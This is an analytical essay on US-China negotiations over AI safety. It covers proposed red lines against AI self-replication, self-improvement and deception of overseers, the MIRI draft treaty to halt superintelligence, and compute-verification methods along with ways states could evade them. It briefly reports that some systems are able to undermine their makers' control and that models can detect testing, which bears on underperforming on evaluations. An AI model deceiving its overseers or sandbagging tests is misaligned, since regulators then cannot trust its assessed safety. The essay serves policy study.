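2. It must not act to gain undue power or influence.
3. It must not make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
4. It must not be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
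5. It must not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

Governments would make developers register models and training runs above a certain level of compute or capability. Developers would have to show convincingly that a model won't cross a line. Countries would need to pass an international audit of their rules to have access to world markets. The signatories also wanted developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

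The line about power covers what a system does, while the lines about copying, hacking and deception cover what it is able to do. A company could therefore break those three just by building a capable model, however well the model behaved. Read literally, the line on hacking probably already rules out some of the leading models of 2026.

The Venice statement of September 2024, which Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces at length, added a procedure in which regulators would set early-warning thresholds somewhat below the red lines. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model crossed one, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a detailed argument that the system is very unlikely to cause harm, and governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue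 afterwards. The scientists also proposed an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and independent funds for research on safety and verification.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories concentrated on deception. Earlier statements had mostly described the danger as a future one, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that this time they said some existing systems were able and inclined to undermine their makers' control. They called for red lines on behaviour that countries could verify, and for research on AI that is safe by design. Companies may find limits on behaviour easier to accept than limits on ability, but nobody can observe a forbidden behaviour until someone has built a system capable of it.

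A fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, dealt mainly with people who misuse AI. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that within a year, groups with very little technical skill would gain some of the hacking abilities of governments. In September, US Treasury Secretary Bessent similarly wanted to discuss keeping powerful models away from such groups. But China's best models are free to download, and nobody can recall a model once people have copies. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open models among the issues the two sides need to settle.

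### A deadline at the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Bengio, Yao and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese company Z.ai has also signed. The call does not endorse a particular list of red lines, but its examples include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on AI that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

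It will almost certainly miss its deadline, because in early December 2026 there is no public sign of such an agreement. The organisers had hoped governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February. Instead, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration supporting trustworthy AI that contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported. The organisers also set a smaller goal for the end of the year, either a UN resolution that invites negotiations or a joint ministerial statement that starts them.

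The campaign has made some progress in deciding which subjects to cover. At each of its workshops, participants independently identified the same six risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. They find it much harder to agree on exact limits. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) says that participants at one such meeting did not all agree on the specific red lines it lists.

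Companies have also struggled to set exact limits. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that they had kept this promise unevenly, and that none of the Chinese signatories had kept it at all.

### When does an AI improve itself?

The first Beijing red line, on copying and self-improvement, shows how hard it can be to turn a widely supported principle into a test.

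Copying is the easier half to test. A tester could put a model in a sealed network and see whether it gets hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), finds a server and starts a working copy. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published red lines and warning signs for self-replication and has tested 18 models against its framework. But the result also depends on whether the company keeps the weights secret. If it does, its security may stop the model from copying itself, but once the weights are published, the same model need only download them to a rented server. A model could therefore cross the line because its owner released it, even if the model itself hadn't changed.

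Self-improvement is much harder to define now that AI does a growing share of AI research. Suppose AI agents at a company think of a better training method, write the code, run the experiments and report the results, and a manager then approves the change. Under the Beijing wording, a system must not be able to improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", so the manager's approval alone would not be enough. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives a similar example but requires only "explicit human authorization", which the company could argue it has. The Beijing wording would forbid fully automated AI research, while the other might forbid only improvements that an AI makes without its owner's permission. American companies that are trying to automate research would fight hard for the weaker wording.

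Negotiators would also need to agree on a numerical limit, perhaps on the share of research that AI does. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work ten times as fast as people could, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research as a whole then goes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/10) times as fast as before.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times |
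| 80% | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times |

An inspector who can't tell whether AI does 80% or 95% of the research work doesn't know whether research is going about four or about seven times as fast. It's also unclear what to count, because AI may write nearly all of a company's code while people still have most of the important ideas.

A limit on how much AI speeds up a company's AI research would come closer to addressing what people fear, but inspectors would have to know how fast the company would have gone without AI. The Washington think tank IFP finds good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says people understand much less about how much this will speed up AI development or what risks it will bring.

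The third option is to give each new model the same set of research problems and count it as over the limit if it solves too many without help. Both countries could run the same test, which is an advantage. However, a developer would want its model to score low, and models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that current tests often look for dangerous abilities instead of verifying that a system is safe, so a low score would be weak evidence of safety. Even METR, which has unusual access to Anthropic, could say only that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

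A rule about procedure would be easier to check. It could require companies to name a person who approves each major change to training, keep records of what their agents did, and wait before using a new model to build the next one. Amodei's proposed delay of 60 to 90 days is one such rule. Procedural rules wouldn't stop a tired manager from approving a change without understanding it, but the two governments could write them down and know when someone had broken them.

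### Slowing the frontier

In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. It did not specify how to do this, and IFP calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies.

The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to settle when the two countries would slow down, and to leave the method for later. Besides the red phone and open research, it proposed three steps:

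- The two sides would define a "genuine security threat" from advanced AI that would require them to slow development.
- Officials, scientists, companies and safety groups would meet regularly to compare how each country uses tests and restrictions.
- Trump and Xi would jointly declare their concern about misalignment and loss of control.

Nobody would have to slow down at first, which makes the proposal much easier to accept than a pause. It also means the proposal might never slow anyone down.

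The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which told Washington in a post before the talks to distinguish such threats from mere technological competition. Beijing suspects that Americans use safety as an excuse to hold China back, so a narrow definition would reassure it. The post also demanded that the United States first prove, through outside audits, that its rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks this demand is mostly met already, because Washington has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while leaving Chinese open models alone, and an Illinois law will require outside audits from January 2028. But audits that only one state requires and that are more than a year away may not impress Chinese negotiators.

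The two governments could also agree on a phrase and mean different things by it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's call in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control". But a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubts that Chinese leaders worry about misalignment in the sense that Western safety researchers do. The day before Xi spoke, the Communist Party's main theory journal published an essay that seemed to treat human control more broadly, as the preservation of people's judgement and power. Chinese officials might therefore consider a chatbot that makes people stop thinking for themselves a loss of control, while their American counterparts might not.

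Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, saying "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." If that is the real reason, a Chinese offer to pause could change the American answer, but nobody will know until one side makes an offer.

### Tool AI instead of AGI

Tegmark would let both countries compete freely over Tool AI, which people can control and use for particular purposes, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Under the national safety standards he wants, a developer would have to show that it could control AGI before building it. Tegmark thinks Tool AI could provide most of the benefits people hope to get from AGI.

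The plan suits Beijing's stated policy rather well, since the AI+ initiative is mainly about using AI in factories, laboratories and offices. American companies would give up more because their plans depend on general systems that work on their own.

The boundary between Tool AI and AGI was also easier to imagine in 2024. Today's leading agents can work on software for a day at a time, search for mathematical proofs and answer medical questions, so they are already general and fairly independent. A strict definition of Tool AI would take popular products off the market, while a loose one would let companies keep improving the same agents until they had AGI. The most likely compromise would be to allow existing systems and forbid stronger ones, which would nearly halt AI development.

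### A halt to superintelligence

Tens of thousands of people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a ban. The ban would last until there is scientific agreement and public support, but the statement does not say what developers would have to stop doing or how anyone would measure public support in China.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote the rules that such a ban would need. Their draft, for MIRI, limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use in training:

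- A training run of more than 10²⁴ operations is forbidden.
- A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and monitoring.
- A smaller run needs neither.
- Further training of an existing model may use no more than 10²³.

These limits are strict enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed Washington in early 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could still use existing models.

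The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more computing power outside a monitored building than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take about two weeks to reach the level that requires approval and about four years to reach the forbidden level. Someone cheating would need many more chips to get there much sooner, and those would be harder to hide.

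Limits on compute alone would soon fail because algorithms improve. Each year developers need about a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability, so after two years they could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Work on safe, specialised AI, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

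The United States and China would form the governing council, and each could veto any decision. Other countries could join. Members would pressure those that refused, starting with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting a project to build superintelligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty, had already borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but MIRI's plan gives far more power to the two countries that matter most. The halt would last until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and reaching that point might take decades.

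Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they think nobody is on course to solve alignment in time. They also concede that neither government is worried enough to sign, so they suggest beginning with transparency and small steps to build trust.

Waiting makes the MIRI researchers' plan harder to carry out. Their draft controls how people train AI, but not how they run it. The researchers warned in November 2025 that if an existing model could already do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, with more intrusive inspections. A year later, companies are using their models for that work.

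## Could either side check that the other was complying?

Neither government is likely to accept a burdensome limit on AI if the other could secretly ignore it. Most plans for verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, focus on chips, because training an advanced model takes thousands of them and only a few companies can make them.

Each country would first declare its AI chips and data centres. The other would use satellites, electricity records and inspections to confirm that the list was complete. Both sides would then monitor how the declared chips were used.

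### Counting the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could record each chip and track it to a declared building. China's own chip factories would have to admit inspectors too.

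Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has matched just 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it searched only for the largest sites.

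Satellites can help find large data centres because the chips produce so much heat that they need visible cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs a row of cooling towers that would look odd beside such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. That is a single study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

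Electricity records have similar limits. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, just as data centres do. Inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, including undeclared ones.

### Watching what the chips do

A declared data centre could run a chatbot one day and train a forbidden model the next, so inspectors would need to tell these uses apart. Scher and colleagues propose limiting how fast chips can exchange data, since large training runs need much faster connections than running a finished model does. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already supplements its visits with round-the-clock surveillance.

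Training also leaves a pattern in a chip's use of electricity. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the pattern of permitted work without any examples of training. It detected all 188 periods of training Kimpson had hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

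This result is impressive, but the test used only one chip running a tiny model. At the same rate, 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips. A dishonest operator could also train a model while inspectors were recording the permitted work used to set the alarm's threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of these recordings, the program completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

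A simpler check would be a single power meter for the whole building. In most large training runs, thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that such a meter could detect this rhythm and that hiding it would be expensive. The method still needs to be tested in a real data centre, and it might miss training in which the chips don't work in step.

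Chips could also provide evidence of compliance, since some have a secure area that can sign a statement about which program the chip ran. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this needs more research before it can verify large training runs, because current versions for AI chips cannot cover a job that uses many chips at once. Confirming which model produced an answer is easier. Cloud companies already sell the underlying technology, and *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that AI companies could adapt it to their products within two or three years if a regulator required it.

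| Method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use, and reliable above about 10 MW |
| On-site inspectors and cameras | Routine at nuclear sites, but no AI treaty uses them yet |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Could start soon, with unclear results |
| Signed proof of which model gave an answer | The technology is on sale, but not built into the main AI products |
| Current sensors on chips | Laboratory prototype |
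| Power meters that detect training | Tested in a mathematical model |
| Signed proof of what a large training run did | Needs more research |
| Recorders for data entering and leaving a site | Designed but not built |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and spying. If each layer had a 30% chance of catching a particular violation and the layers were fully independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would catch it. The true figure would be lower, because a government that can silence its engineers can probably also interfere with its sensors. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade the technical layers until much more research has been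 done.

### How many chips would a violation need?

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 29,000 of these chips. They would use about 29 MW, so satellites should find the site unless someone has hidden it.

If algorithms become three times as efficient, developers can get the same result with about 9,700 chips, slightly too few for satellites to detect reliably. Even without better algorithms, a developer who cheated could get that result with about 7,900 chips by running them for a year.

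Threefold progress in a year is near the low end of current estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives this figure from the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a similar estimate, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and gets a median of about 10, with a range of 2 to 400. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end, but it covers only how quickly developers can match a capability that someone else has already reached.

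Ten times a year is a reasonable central estimate, but it is very uncertain. The table shows how many chips a 100-day run would need to match what 10²⁶ operations achieve today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9,700 | 3,200 | 3.1 years |
| 10 times | 2,900 | 290 | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 480 | 8 | 10 months |

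The lower rows may be too pessimistic for a small secret project. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 could have come from two changes that help more as developers use more compute. A project with a few hundred chips would have gained less from them.

However, estimates based on older data may miss a recent acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text after the first stage of training. The models' prediction error, known as loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute also reduces loss, so this result doesn't give a new estimate of efficiency.

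*The Closing Window* (2026) explains that as algorithms improve, governments would have to keep lowering any limit on compute until dangerous training could fit into small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics card were enough for such training, controlling compute would probably no longer work.

The proposed limits on training runs differ by a factor of 1,000. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* forbids runs above 10²⁷ operations, a limit that about 290,000 chips would reach in 100 days. MIRI's draft treaty forbids runs above 10²⁴, which about 290 chips would reach in the same time. Satellites could help enforce ControlAI's limit but couldn't enforce MIRI's, so MIRI wants nearly all AI chips in monitored buildings, where inspectors can count them.

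Counting chips also works better the earlier it starts. Once inspectors track every new chip, a side that cheats has to use chips it hid beforehand. The longer the two sides wait, the larger that hidden stock can grow and the fewer chips a violation takes.

### Ways round the limits

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. The run of 10²⁶ operations would need a number of chips within that range. A million missing chips would be enough for 34 such runs at once if one government had them all, but it is very unlikely that one does. Builders, electricians and engineers would know about a hidden site, and any of them might talk.

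Either side could hide a training run by splitting 29,000 chips among 29 sites of 1,000 each, none of which would stand out in a satellite image. Slow connections between sites make this less efficient, but the methods are improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, therefore warns that it may be hard to exempt even data centres with a few hundred chips from inspection. Inspecting them all would cost much more and affect many harmless businesses.

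A limit on training does little to stop someone who steals a finished model or downloads an open one, because they don't need to repeat the original training run. MIRI's draft allows further training of an existing model, up to the amount that 29 chips could do in about 100 days. Satellites would not detect a cheat who used several times as many chips. Running many copies of a model takes many chips, so inspectors could look for large-scale use in declared data centres. The two countries would still have to protect dangerous models and agree not to publish them.

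Some research needs little compute, since a good idea can come from a few people and some small experiments. Several proposals suggest that officials interview researchers or monitor their workplaces, but this is intrusive and would miss the work that AI agents do.

Measuring the finished models might catch some of these gains. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposes loss as a shared measure of progress that could inform safety standards. Companies could agree not to go beyond a given level until they could better understand and monitor their models. This measure would account for better algorithms as well as extra chips. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve scientific problems. A company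 could stay within a limit on loss and still make its model much more capable. Inspectors would also need access to the real model, because a company near the limit would want to show them a weaker one.

### Inspections that expose secrets

An inspector who could see everything in a data centre could steal the model, and a complete list of data centres would help a government planning to sabotage them.

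Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would let inspectors check a company's records without reading them. It would work roughly like this:

1. The device sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world.
2. It computes a hash of the data that passes through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but doesn't reveal what the data says.
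3. The inspectors keep the hashes, and the company keeps the data.
4. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random. The company sends the matching data to a secure computing centre, which checks it against the company's declaration without showing it to the inspectors.

Random checks can be very effective. If a company misreports a fraction *p* of its records, the chance that *k* checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

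The company could watch everything the device sent to the inspectors, and neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to smuggle out the results of secret work, but it would not make the work itself harder to do. It also depends on guards to make sure there are no other cables, and on a secure computing centre that both countries accept.

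Gardels reports that the scientists who met in Venice in 2024 wanted international teams to develop and stress-test such methods. If the two sides developed them together, each would be less likely to suspect that the other had built in a way to spy.

### Missiles and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is an example of successful verification. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each country gave the other a list of its missiles and bases, and inspectors then went to count them. American inspectors also monitored the gates of a factory at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. They could X-ray suspicious cargo as it left. Inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing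 a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992. Countries negotiated for years over adding inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

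Large training runs, like missiles, need scarce equipment that comes from a few factories and that inspectors can count. Unlike missiles, though, AI models of a given capability need ten times less computing power to train every year, and people can copy them by downloading them. The chips also have civilian uses, such as running hospital software, so a treaty has to control how people use them. This is much harder than checking that medium-range missiles, which have no civilian use, don't exist.

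Research on algorithms and changes to open models are more like biology, where a small laboratory can do either harmless or dangerous work and much of what matters is knowledge. Verification could probably work for the largest training runs if it began soon, but it looks much weaker for small projects and research, and better sensors wouldn't help much there.

### How much checking does each proposal need?

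During the Senate's debate on the INF Treaty, the American negotiator Paul Nitze suggested a practical standard for verification. It only had to catch important violations, and early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheat any benefit.

By this standard, China would need stronger checks on a pause than the United States would. If American inspectors discovered a secret Chinese training run after two months, American companies could resume work and would probably still be ahead, because they began with a lead of about six months. A secret American run would extend that lead, and China has fewer chips to respond with.

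Incident warnings need very little verification. The channel that the two governments agreed on in September (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*) does not require either country to give up any capability. If one side keeps quiet about an accident, the other is no worse off than it was without the channel. Shared safety research also needs little checking, because other scientists can try out a published method themselves.

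To check compliance with red lines, each side would also need to test the other's models. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check. Americans can already test China's open models without permission, but Chinese testers would need access to the American models that companies keep private. Both sides would need access to the other's unreleased models, which are likely to be the most dangerous.

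Limits on the pace of AI development and a ban on AGI that still allows Tool AI need strong verification, because a company could keep a forbidden model for its own research. A halt to superintelligence needs it most, because one side could gain an enormous advantage by cheating successfully even once. A halt would be easier to verify if governments switched the chips off, because inspectors can confirm that a building has no power much more reliably than they can tell what thousands of running chips are doing. But that would shut down the AI services that more than a billion people use, so any halt that governments are likely to accept would depend on verification methods that are still mostly prototypes or designs.

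## Why do supporters of racing think cooperation with China would fail?

Better sensors would not satisfy most supporters of racing, because they also doubt Beijing's motives and dislike the terms a deal would probably involve. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a supporter of racing who leads the American side of the talks, said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

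Remler (2026) set out much of the security case in *Red Lines* that same month. He used to advise the State Department and now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Despite its title, *Red Lines* is about the danger from Chinese models, not the limits scientists have proposed.

### Beijing breaks its agreements

Supporters of racing usually cite the cyber-espionage accord of September 2015 as evidence that China breaks its agreements. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping declared that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage (Segal, *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*). In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the accord (Reuters, *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*).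 An Australian think tank had found that China was breaking, or probably breaking, this accord and similar ones with Australia and Germany (Segal, *China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property*).

But Joyce also said the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. The security company FireEye studied 182 break-ins at American targets by 72 Chinese groups. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, it found more than 60 active operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen around the time of the accord, and only a handful afterwards. So roughly two-thirds of the fall came before the accord. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, according to CIO's *IP theft declining just more stealthy*, and credited not only American pressure but also public exposure of the hacking and Xi's reforms of the army.

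Part of the decline may only have reflected a change in who did the hacking. China Digital Times' *Chinese Hacking Activity Despite Continued Threats* (2016) reports that American intelligence officials believed much of the work had moved from the army to China's intelligence agencies, which could say they were after national security secrets. The accord left room for this because it covered only theft for commercial gain, and some secrets, such as the design of a satellite, are both military and commercial. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* (2018) explains that Washington had wanted its own agencies to remain free to do other kinds of spying. Some observers also suspected that the hackers had become harder to detect.

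US agencies took different positions on whether China had breached the 2015 espionage agreement. In spring 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of violating it, in a report that helped to justify new tariffs. That July the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's compliance (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

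China therefore seems to have partly complied for two or three years, while it feared American penalties. That is longer than the extra time Amodei hopes to gain for alignment, so even an agreement that lasted only that long might be worth having. But a country could gain far more by secretly building AGI than by stealing one more blueprint. The accord's worst flaw was defining the offence by its purpose, which let each side relabel what it was doing. A ban on AI research "for military advantage" would fail in the same way. A limit on the number of chips in a building would be much harder to evade by relabelling.

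Remler's example is the Biological Weapons Convention. The State Department has complained for years that China does biological research with possible military uses, and that it never proved it had dismantled its old weapons programme. China also cancelled meetings with American officials about the convention in 2021 and 2022. This record is a good reason to distrust a Chinese promise that nobody can check, but it is weaker evidence that China cheated, because the convention has no inspectors who could settle the matter.

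Promises may hold up somewhat better when outsiders can count what is delivered. In November 2025, Bessent said China was on schedule to buy at least 87.5 million tonnes of American soybeans over three and a half years (Transport Topics, *Trump, Xi May Hold 4 Meetings in 2026*, 2025). By the following July, he was telling Beijing he expected it to "fully meet its commitments" on farm goods and rare earths (Transport Topics, 2026), which suggests he had become less sure.

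China's record justifies refusing any agreement that depends on trust, but it does not show that China would break an agreement if the United States could detect and punish violations.

### Talks are a way to catch up

Supporters of racing also suspect that Beijing negotiates to gain time or to get chips. A source familiar with the trade talks complained that Washington had "provided China time to reverse course" and that China had escalated instead, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in early September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. China called the accusation groundless.

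American chip controls are a test of this suspicion, and so far talks have not stopped the United States from tightening them. The rule that restricts Chinese use of advanced American chips abroad took effect on 19 November, the second day of the Shenzhen summit where Trump had planned to meet Xi and advance the SI Dialogue.

The US government has also been willing to relax some controls, and the clearest pressure to do so comes from American business. Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, writes that you cannot claim to be winning the race "while handing your competitor the tools to catch up". She blames the government for putting commercial interests ahead of security. Her worry applies more to lobbying by Nvidia than to scientists who want to compare safety tests.

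Still, the suspicion has some basis. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that AI, trade and rare earths were all on the agenda when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in September. Chinese negotiators could easily ask for chips in return for a promise about safety. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the chip controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects an outcome between the two.

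Washington could protect itself by refusing to discuss chips in the safety talks and by sharing only information that doesn't help anyone build a better model. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, recommends a similar mix of containment and cooperation for technology in general. But China would then get less out of the talks, and so would probably concede less.

### Chinese safety language is tactical

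Remler calls advocates of cooperation "willfully ignorant" of how the Communist Party uses AI safety as a tool of state power. He argues that Chinese diplomats don't define "AI safety" abroad because its meaning at home is authoritarian. Chinese law requires AI to reflect "socialist core values" and to refuse to produce content that subverts the state. An official 2025 framework lists "challenges to existing social order" as a safety risk. Beijing also prefers to discuss AI at the United Nations, where Remler thinks it can build a coalition of developing countries and exclude independent groups.

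Remler is right that the two governments can mean different things by the same words. But he doesn't examine the possibility that a party that tolerates no rival centre of power has its own obvious reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. He mostly leaves uncontrolled AI to other researchers, because his framework covers risks from Communist Party rule, and he allows that cooperation may have merits "on narrow technical questions". His report is therefore strong evidence about censorship and surveillance, but it offers little evidence about whether China would cooperate against loss of control.

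China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by warning against "fear-mongering", which also fits badly with the idea that Beijing talks about safety only to slow America down. If that were its aim, Beijing should have been delighted when American companies offered to slow down. It may have disliked the chip controls in Amodei's plan more than it liked the slowdown, or it may not believe in the danger yet, which would be a different obstacle to cooperation.

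In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer thinks the rejection probably reflected geopolitics, and that Beijing may reconsider once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because American companies changed their minds after their own incidents.

Sincerity hardly matters for some agreements. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two sides don't need to trust each other before setting up a system to warn each other about AI incidents. They need only accept that both are vulnerable. Sincerity matters much more for promises about research, because a government that didn't believe in the danger would have little reason to keep them when it could break them undetected.

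### A pause helps whoever is behind

Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump has said slowing down would help China catch up. Leavy (2026) makes the same argument in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. People who worry about safety often accept part of this argument. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that building AI carefully is "in genuine tension with" the need for democracies to stay ahead (quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*). josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, supports a slowdown but explains to other supporters why the United States could not make one work alone.

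The charge is correct only about a one-sided pause. Suppose the United States leads by six months, and each country keeps its present speed except where the table shows a change.

| What the two countries do | What happens to the American lead |
|---|---|
| Both continue | It stays at six months |
| Only the United States slows to half speed | China draws level after 12 months |
| Only the United States stops | China draws level after six months |
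| Both slow to half speed | China needs 12 months to reach today's American level, instead of six |
| Both stop | China never reaches today's American level |

If both countries slow down equally, the American lead lasts longer. China would probably catch up more slowly than the second and third rows show, because its companies learn so much from American models. A mutual pause could still help China if China cheated and the United States didn't, which is a problem of verification.

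Hawks who call a pause a gift to China are usually picturing a pause by the United States alone. With a mutual pause, the harder problem is persuading China to accept it. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any agreement on pace that keeps it permanently in second place.

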